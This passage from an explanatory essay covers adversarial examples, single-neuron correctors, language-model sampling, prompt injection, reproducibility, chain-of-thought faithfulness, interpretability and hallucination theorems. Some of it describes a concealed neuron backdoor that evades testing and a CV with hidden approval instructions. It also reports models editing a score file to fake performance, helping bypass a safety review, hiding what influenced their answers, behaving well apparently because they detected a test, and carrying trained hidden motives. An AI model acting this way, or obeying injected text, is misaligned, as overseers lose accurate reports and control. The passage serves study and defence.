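Adding values to each input also changes how far apart the inputs are. An input with d values can be treated as a point in d dimensions. Suppose these points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. Shrinking the ball to radius r multiplies its volume by r^d, so the share of points outside the smaller ball is 1 − r^d. With r = 0.95, the share of points within 0.05 of the surface is 23 per cent in five dimensions and 99.4 per cent in 100.

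This is an example of *concentration of measure*, and the surface has a similar property. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points lie close to any given equator. If the sphere has radius 1 and the space has d dimensions, the typical distance from the equator is about 1/√d. This is 0.45 in five dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. If a model gave one answer for each half of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a typical input would be 0.018 from the border between the two answers.

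The same holds when errors are rare. Suppose a model is wrong on 1 per cent of the sphere. Among regions of that size, a round cap has the fewest points near it, so a calculation for the cap gives a bound that holds for every shape. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 99 per cent of the sphere lies within about 0.084 of an error, a short distance given that two random points are typically 1.41 apart. In five dimensions, the same calculation gives about 1.8 on a sphere only 2 across. That guarantee is almost useless, and a designer may be able to keep the errors far from the inputs that matter.

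An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. A person looking at an altered photograph often notices no difference. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats inputs as points on a sphere and considers a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of it. For a random input that truly belongs to that class, the paper proves a lower limit on the probability that the classifier mislabels either the input or some point within a chosen distance of it. If the data are evenly spread, this limit approaches 1 exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

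The theorem's guarantee becomes weaker as the data crowd into a small part of the space, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Counting the values in an input can therefore exaggerate the problem. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, point out that data lying along a straight line are one-dimensional, however many attributes each record has. A form with 50 fields that all follow from a person's income would behave like a form with one field. The theorem alone is not enough to tell whether a particular photo classifier is vulnerable. There is direct evidence for the traffic sign classifiers in the competition, where α,β-CROWN found a small change that altered the result in 36 of 45 cases.

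*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) locates the problem in training instead. It proves that for certain classification problems, training a network whose architecture is fixed in advance produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that tiny changes to an input can alter its answer. Accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems, but their size must be able to vary with the input. The result does not assume evenly spread data, but it concerns problems chosen to show that the failure can occur, and does not establish how often practical problems are of this type. Both results are about small changes to an input. Other theorems address whether a language model's statements are true.

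### Correcting a single error

High dimension also has an advantage, because a flat cut can usually separate any point from all the others. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved how often this happens. By contrast, if someone scatters a hundred dots on a sheet of paper, most have neighbours on every side, and no straight line can separate one of those from the rest.

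Draw M points independently and evenly from a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and choose any number r between 0 and 1. The probability that every point can be separated from all the others by a flat cut is at least

1 − M r^n − ½ M(M − 1)(1 − r²)^(n/2).

The proof adds up the probabilities of the ways in which separation might fail. Each of the M points has probability r^n of lying within r of the centre. If a point lies farther out, a cut at distance r from the centre, at right angles to the line from the centre to the point, slices off a cap containing it. The cut fails if another point falls into the cap. Because the cap is small, each of the other M − 1 points does so with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(n/2). Subtracting these probabilities for all M points from 1 gives the bound.

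In n = 100 dimensions with r = 1/√2, the probability that a single cut can isolate any one of 2.7 million points is at least about 0.997. For ten points in ten dimensions with the same r, this lower bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Engineers can repair a known mistake in a model by adding a *corrector*, a small program that recognises the situation in which the error occurred and replaces the answer. It can use the model's inputs, outputs and internal signals. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin require a corrector to be simple and quick to train, and to preserve the model's existing skills and earlier corrections. If a single flat boundary can separate the error from all the correctly handled cases, the corrector needs only one neuron, and a formula gives its weights directly, without any retraining. Engineers can add further correctors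 in a chain, each repairing the combined system of the model and the correctors before it.

The review by Gorban and colleagues describes a test on a pedestrian-detection network trained on 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. The researchers picked 25 false detections and used the network's internal signals to separate them from correct ones. When they kept more than 87 dimensions of the signals, one neuron removed all 25 errors without harming performance on the training images. With 50 dimensions or fewer, the separation was imperfect. On street video from Nottingham, a single cut removed more than ten false detections with no loss of performance, but as the researchers corrected more of them, the network gradually missed more real pedestrians.

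A corrector for one error works on new cases only if they resemble that error. It may also change the answer for a new case that the model would have handled well. The theorem cannot rule this out because it applies only to a stated set of points.

The theorem's assumption of evenly spread data is also unrealistic, though later versions relax it considerably. Grechuk and colleagues present one version for a new random point and a fixed set of other points, which may lie anywhere in the ball. In 100 dimensions, a cut will separate the new point from 828,180 others with 99 per cent probability, even if the new point comes from a distribution up to 3.1 × 10^12 times denser in places than an even spread. In ten dimensions, the corresponding theorem covers less than one point. These theorems generally exclude data with a high probability of falling in an extremely small volume. Gorban, Grechuk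 and colleagues (2021) note in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* that real data often form such clusters. They developed separate theorems for clustered data, along with correctors that deal with groups of similar errors together.

### The same property as a weakness

Grechuk and colleagues state that the ability to correct a system also makes it possible to attack it. An attacker adds a small classifier that recognises a chosen input and changes the system's answer from right to wrong. The attack leaves other cases undisturbed for the same mathematical reason that a good correction does.

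This makes such an attack hard to find by testing. Suppose the allowance office used a generative model to read letters, and an employee with access to it added a neuron that responded only to one applicant's letter. The office could run the old and new versions on a million stored letters and find no difference, unless that applicant's letter was among them. Comparing the two versions' files would show that the model had changed, but not what the change did. In the rule-based program, the employee would have to write a rule that singled out the applicant by the entries on her form. An auditor could read that rule in the code and see it in the trace of her case.

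## How a generative model produces an answer, and how far it can be steered and audited

If the office in the allowance example used a language model to answer the woman's letter, the model would produce the reply one token (a small piece of text) at a time.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At every step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

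p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the *temperature*, a setting the operator chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer asks for a refund. The toy model has only four tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add to about 19.13. The first action therefore has a probability of 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637.

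| Temperature | Look up the order | Pass to a person | Ask a question | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

To sample, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the first action, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects the second, and so on. If a thousand customers sent the same request, the system would refuse about 19 of them at temperature 1, about 79 at temperature 2, and about one at temperature 0.5.

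Lowering the temperature never changes which token has the highest score, so if that token is wrong, the error becomes more frequent. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually just take the highest-scoring token every time, a method called *greedy decoding*. Operators can also restrict sampling to the few most likely tokens. In the example, a limit of three would rule out refusal, even for a customer whom the company ought to refuse.

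The model adds each token it chooses to the text it uses to calculate the next scores, so one early choice can affect everything that follows. If a reply to the woman begins with "Unfortunately", the most likely continuation is a refusal, whatever her savings are.

### What the two stages of training change

The scores depend on the model's parameters, also called weights. In the first stage, a training program runs the model on a huge collection of text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It then changes the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The result is a *base model*, which continues a text the way similar texts continue. Given a question about benefits, it may produce a list of further questions, because many web pages contain such lists.

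In the second stage, *post-training*, developers adjust the same weights again to make desired behaviour more likely, such as answering the question and declining dangerous requests. They do not add a separate list of rules. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two stages in the company's own model, Claude. It uses a tool called the J-lens to examine *activations*, the numbers a model calculates while processing text. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word later.

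In one test, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the risk. The patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the post-trained model while it was still processing the user's message, but in the base model only once it had started writing a response. Post-training had changed how the model processed the message as well as how it worded its reply.

### Why nobody can look up a rule in the weights

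The allowance program has the savings limit of 10,000 in one line of code. A language model trained on documents about the allowance might also answer "10,000" when asked for the limit, but no single weight holds that number. The model calculates the answer using a very large number of weights, which also help produce answers about other subjects.

Researchers can find some concepts in a model's activations and change them. Anthropic researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent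 and currency all changed to match.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that an owner could not correct a fact by changing it in one place. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An office that changed what a model states about a rule therefore could not assume that it had also changed how the model applies the rule. These patterns also exist only while the model is processing a text, so replacing one does not change the model's weights.

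### Steering with instructions and documents

The simplest way to steer a model is to put written instructions before every request. The office could include the allowance rule and directions for drafting a reply. Staff can read and change these instructions in minutes, and the office knows exactly what text the model received. But the office has no guarantee that the model will follow the instructions, or that each one will affect only the intended behaviour.

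Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that searches for unexpected behaviour in model responses and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case they highlighted, a model invented a file name because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. In another case, an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" led a model to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review. The allowance office could cause an error like the first by telling its model to return only the amount of the award, since this would leave no place to mention the doubtful 7,000.

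An office can also connect the model to a search program that finds relevant passages in documents such as the current regulations and adds them to the prompt. When the law changes, staff can replace the document without retraining the model. If the office records the passages, an auditor can see which ones the model received for each case. However, the search may return the wrong passage. Even with the right one, the model calculates its reply from the whole prompt and its weights, and nothing forces it to rely on the regulations.

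### Instructions and data in one channel

The instructions, the regulations and the applicant's letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens. An applicant can therefore write something in her letter that the model treats as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The paper compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in databases.

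Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Careless programmers used to build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed on a website. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL into the name field could make the database reveal or change its records. Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the applicant whose name is ___", and supplies the visitor's entry separately. The database treats anything in the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

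A language model has no such blank. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can train models to give priority to their operator's instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt come from outsiders. These measures make an attack harder but do not separate instructions from data as a database does. Filters that block known phrases are weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in too many ways to list.

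In David C's expert judgement, there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Models can sometimes detect an attack. When Claude processed search results designed to manipulate it, Anthropic's researchers found the patterns for "injection" and "fake" in its activations. But an office cannot rely on a model detecting every attack. David C therefore recommends using ordinary programs outside the model to limit what the whole system can do. One policy is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more powers than the outsider. A model that reads applicants' letters could then draft a reply but not order a payment, because an applicant cannot order one.

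### Further training and direct editing

Developers can also change the weights through further training, which can make a behaviour much more common but does not guarantee it in every case. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites a related method called prefix tuning, which trains a short block of numbers that influences how the model processes everything after it. This raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen-2.7B, an older model, from 59 to 92 per cent, but later work cited in the paper found that the method may make programs less likely to work as intended.

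Further training can have unintended effects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that researchers traced this to some of the training data. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues of models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The training made the models rely more on hints that helped them get the reward, but these hints appeared in less than 2 per cent of their written reasoning, so someone who checked only that reasoning would have missed nearly all of this reliance.

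Direct editing is meant to be more precise. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate a small change to selected weights that should replace one fact with another. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested such methods on an older chat model. On one set of questions, ROME produced the new answer 96 per cent of the time and MEMIT 95 per cent under the usual test. Under more realistic conditions, these rates fell to 74 and 69 per cent.

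Edits can also fail when someone rewords the question. On a second set of questions, ROME succeeded in almost every case with the original wording but in only 45 per cent with a different wording, even under the usual test. If the office used ROME to raise the savings limit, the model might tell one applicant the new limit and tell another, who worded the question differently, the old one.

A successful edit can still damage unrelated answers, so researchers have to check many other texts for side effects. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) edits models to stop them repeating passages from their training data. It compares next-token probabilities in random contexts before and after an edit, and applies 100 edits in succession to test whether side effects accumulate.

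### Getting the same output twice

An auditor examining a reply may first try to reproduce it. At temperature zero, the same prompt should always give the same reply, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The company's researchers asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

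The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

A server usually processes requests from several users together in a *batch*. Its software divides up the additions in whichever way is fastest for that batch size, so their order can change with the number of other people using the service. A different order changes the model's scores very slightly, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores. The replies then diverge from that point.

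Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. The fix made the system slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. The overhead can be much higher under other conditions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the fixed order reduced how much work a server could do by up to 74 per cent.

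CoRun is a faster alternative. It processes each new prompt on its own, then generates the replies in batches, which it pads with dummy entries to keep their size constant. The server can then use the fastest method for that size without changing the order of addition. In one measurement, a step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed-order method and 32.6 with CoRun.

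Sampled replies can be repeatable too. The program computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence. To reproduce a reply, an office would have to keep the seed, the full prompt with any retrieved documents, and the exact model. Zhao and colleagues promise identical results only on the same hardware and software, so the office would have to keep those too, perhaps for years if an applicant could appeal. An office that uses a model on another company's servers usually cannot control all of these. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed alone usually cannot remove the variation in such services.

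*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, and the results above support this. But a repeatable model can still react to changes that should make no difference. Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to explain a short program, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for a random number. When they renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which did not change what the program does, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

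### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning is also generated text, though it looks like the trace of a rule-based program. To test whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

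Young tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time and the most faithful 89.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint, although one had influenced their answer.

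These percentages are approximate because researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same responses by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also use planted hints, while a real letter contains many possible influences that nobody has marked in advance. Even so, the results show that an auditor cannot treat a model's stated reasons as a record of how it reached an answer.

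The final answer may be even less informative than the chain of thought. By counting keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A public office would normally send an applicant only the final answer. If it also kept the reasoning, an auditor would have more evidence of what had influenced the answer, but not a complete account.

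### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers in *interpretability* study the calculations inside a model, so they do not have to rely on what it writes. Anthropic's work with the J-lens is a notable recent advance because it can reveal facts missing from the output. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead of improving the system. The pattern for "manipulation" appeared in the model's activations as it wrote the false values.

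Another experiment used a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in its processing of the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that it was being tested. An auditor could not have discovered this from the replies alone.

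The patterns that the J-lens reads make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in them cannot rule out a problem. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, and the company calls the tool imperfect.

Other tools produce explanations in sentences, which are easier to read but can be false. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* translates a model's activations into text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In one test, auditors examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They identified the motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this tool, and in less than 3 per cent without it. The tool also sometimes described phrases that were not in the text the model was processing.

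Karvonen and colleagues tested such tools on a more ordinary task, in which an AI system had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The system could read the original conversation and, in some trials, use one of three interpretability tools, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. The J-lens was not among the tools tested, so the result does not directly apply to it.

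Auditors can test such causes directly by changing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues' system does this automatically for about one or two dollars per behaviour. The allowance office could delete the sentence about the 7,000 from the woman's letter, generate thirty replies to each version and compare the awards. This would show how much that sentence affected the model's treatment of her case, but not how the model would treat another applicant who described the same kind of payment in different words.

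## Why language models make errors: what the theorems prove

Rerunning a model on altered letters can reveal the cause of one error, but not whether developers could ever remove every error. Researchers have used mathematics to look for an answer. Their theorems, like those about errors that lie close to correct inputs, hold only under stated assumptions, and some apply to rule-based programs as much as to language models.

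### An answer key that defeats every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world with infinitely many questions, each with exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. They define a language model as any program that always produces an output, and they count it as hallucinating if its output differs from f's answer on even one question.

Their proof uses the *diagonal argument*, which the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put all the models in a numbered list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number the questions too. The top corner of the resulting table might look like this:

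| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Answer key | no | yes | no |

The key reverses model 1's answer to question 1, model 2's answer to question 2, and so on down the diagonal, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A computer could produce this key. To find the entry for question 50, for example, it would run model 50 on question 50 and reverse the answer.

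If answers can be any text, a similar answer key makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The key's answer to question 50, for example, differs from the answers of all the first 50 models. So model 5 is wrong on question 5 and on every later question.

The argument requires a list of models that a computer can generate. Xu and colleagues note that such a list can include all existing language models, since their computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A list can also contain just one model, so every model fails to match some answer key. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable in any model used as a general problem solver, whatever its design or training.

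However, the proof starts with the models and then constructs an answer key that contradicts them. In practice, the key usually comes first. The rules of addition fixed the answer to every sum before anyone wrote a calculator program, and a short program matches that key on every sum its memory can hold. The allowance rule likewise fixes an award for every form. The theorem rules out only a model that could learn any key someone devised. It does not imply that a language model must get any particular sum or award wrong.

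Xu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their results. A model that never answers makes no errors, and their theorem about individual models does not apply to one that can consult a knowledge base or use symbolic reasoning, because it then has information about the correct answers beyond its training examples. The theorem does not apply to a rule-based program either, if its programmers have given it the correct rule. If they had to guess the rule from examples, and it could be anything, they would be no better off than the language model. Xu and colleagues also conclude that nobody should let a language model make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. This may be good advice, but it goes further than the theorem, which gives no error rate for any real task.

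Some of their examples do concern problems that a user might pose, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only a and b. There are 2^n such strings, or about 1.1 trillion for n = 40. If a program's computing time grows only as a power of n, it cannot finish the list once n is large enough, whether or not it is a language model.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar argument for the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever finish running. If a model made only finitely many errors on this task, a programmer could store the correct answers to those cases in a table and use the model for all the others. The table and the model together would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the model must make infinitely many errors. The argument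 applies to any program that must always answer yes or no, but not to one that may answer "I don't know". It also does not prevent a benefits program written in Catala from being checked, because Catala has no loops and its programs always finish.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but argue that the number of errors matters less than their probability. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but fewer than one user in a million encounters one.

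Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any answer key and any fixed distribution of questions, a suitable training method can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as developers like, given enough correct training data. The proof uses a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns empty text for anything else. Very long questions are rare, so failing on them adds little to the probability of an error. There are finitely many shorter questions, so enough training data will include nearly every question users ask.

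The amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and there are far too many possible 50-token messages to store. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this growth if it has to work for every possible key. They think real language models need less data, because a model can exploit regularities in language, but their theorems do not cover those regularities. The theorems do establish that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people meet in practice. If errors are common, the cause must lie in the data, the training method or the available computing power.

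Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether a very small error rate is acceptable depends on the use. They note that engineers who compress data routinely ignore events of arbitrarily small probability. A public office might not be able to do so, because if it answered ten million letters a year with an error rate of one in a million, about ten people a year would receive a wrong reply.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who is not the Xu of the diagonal argument, objects to both sides. The diagonal argument is weakened because real questions and answers have a limited length, so enough data could in theory cover them all, and because "I don't know" should not count as an error. But Suzuki and colleagues assume that future questions will resemble the training data, whereas Bowen Xu's *open world assumption* is that a system will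 meet tasks and circumstances that nobody could foresee.

Bowen Xu distinguishes false memorisation from false generalisation. In false memorisation, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct the error. In false generalisation, a model extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern fails. Bertrand Russell's turkey made this mistake when it was fed every day and concluded that it always would be, but was then slaughtered. More data cannot rule out such errors, and a second model used to detect them can make the same kind of error because it also has to generalise.

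This is a philosophical argument in the tradition of David Hume, not a theorem. It is a good reason to distrust any promise of zero errors in changing circumstances, but it also applies to people and does not show how often errors will occur. It is weakest where somebody has written down the rule. The allowance program does not extrapolate from past awards when it processes a new combination of savings and income, so its answer is wrong only if the rule is wrong or out of date.

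### From judging statements to generating them

Statistical theorems can give an error rate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, study a base model before any post-training. They assume that everything in the training text is true, which favours the model because false training text would normally lead to more errors.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E. They find a lower limit for this rate by comparing generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

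Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors picked evenly at random from E. Any base model can serve as a judge. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as an error. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that the model gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

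err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration and is usually small in a base model. The formula follows from the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model classifies a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, it gives low probability to some of the statements in the training text. If these make up 30 per cent of the text, the model must also generate low-probability statements 30 per cent of the time, to within δ. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the remaining low-probability statements must be errors.

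The same reasoning covers errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the sentence does not have this problem.

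Kalai and colleagues describe a more recent case. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, was asked ten times to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. The related DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D. Under the formula, errors are unavoidable only for a model that cannot distinguish valid statements from false ones, and better models often can.

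### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts of the same kind, so there is no pattern for a better model to find. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a limit that depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data.

The setting has N training samples, each pairing a question with either its answer or "I don't know". The correct answer to each question is random and independent of the others. A question is a *singleton* if it appears exactly once with an answer, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

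Singletons can be used to estimate how much is missing from the data. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. If she sets aside one record at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its species does not appear among the other 99. The chance that her next bird will belong to a new species is therefore also about 20 per cent. This method of estimation goes back to Turing. Similarly, a singleton rate of 20 per cent suggests that about a fifth of future questions will concern facts absent from the training data, where a model can only guess or abstain.

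The theorem turns this into a bound that holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies. A birthday has 364. With 100 million samples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | given | 0.2000 |
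| Correction for the number of wrong answers | 2 / 364 | 0.0055 |
| Correction for the sample size | (35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000 | 0.0146 |
| Lower limit before subtracting δ | 0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 | 0.180 |

The base model will therefore give a wrong birthday in at least about 18 per cent of its responses, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some method has δ = 0 and an error rate of at most about 20.1 per cent for these numbers, so the lower limit is nearly as high as it could be. The theorem provides no information for small samples because the correction for sample size is too large. With 10,000 samples, that correction alone is 0.90, which makes the limit negative.

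The 18 per cent is an average over all questions, weighted by how often people ask them. A model will rarely be wrong about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts. The theorem also does not apply to answers that follow from a rule. In the allowance example, a model can learn how the award of 90 depends on the woman's savings and income, whereas her case number would be an arbitrary fact.

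### Calibration and the abstaining database

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true. The term δ measures one aspect of calibration. It is the difference between two shares, that of the training text and that of the model's own output, to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. An auditor can estimate both shares by sampling. If they are 70 and 75 per cent, δ is 0.05, and the limit in the birthday example falls from 18 to 13 per cent.

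Kalai and colleagues explain that δ is usually small after the first stage of training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to text that actually occurs. If the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor would improve the model's score, and training normally finds such a simple improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning.

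A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this. If 90 per cent of the training samples contain an answer, such a model has a δ of 0.9, so the lower limit on its error rate falls below zero. A calibrated base model must answer about as often as the people who wrote its training text, even when it has no basis for an answer.

Kalai and colleagues therefore state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If its database is correct, the program never makes an error. It would imitate ordinary text very badly, but it does not need to. Its drawback is low coverage, meaning that it answers only a small share of questions. The allowance program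 would be similar if it sent every case outside its rules to a clerk.

If developers can train a model to abstain, the theorem does not explain why models still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

### Disputes over the cause

Three months later, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) rejected this explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, must produce a next token whatever the question and has no internal sign that it lacks a fact. In their view, better tests might change how often a model writes "I don't know", but the phrase would still be a learned pattern of words. As evidence, they describe the Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks a model's answers against a store of structured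 facts and blocks any it cannot confirm. In their experiments on American rivers and on philosophers, the program let no false answers through.

The rebuttal does not affect the theorems, which make no assumptions about network design. Both sides agree that base models make errors, but they disagree over whether post-training can teach a model to abstain in the right cases. Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence on this point is weak. The abstaining database blocks false answers because it already holds the correct facts, and its success does not prove that other methods could not reduce them. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's activations helped predict whether its answer was right. This counts against the claim that a transformer has no internal sign of missing knowledge, though such a sign may be unreliable.

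Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid errors simply by being badly calibrated. They use a simpler setting, introduced by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, in which the model generates statements without being given a question. They prove that a model that *innovates*, meaning that it gives any probability at all to statements outside the training data, will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

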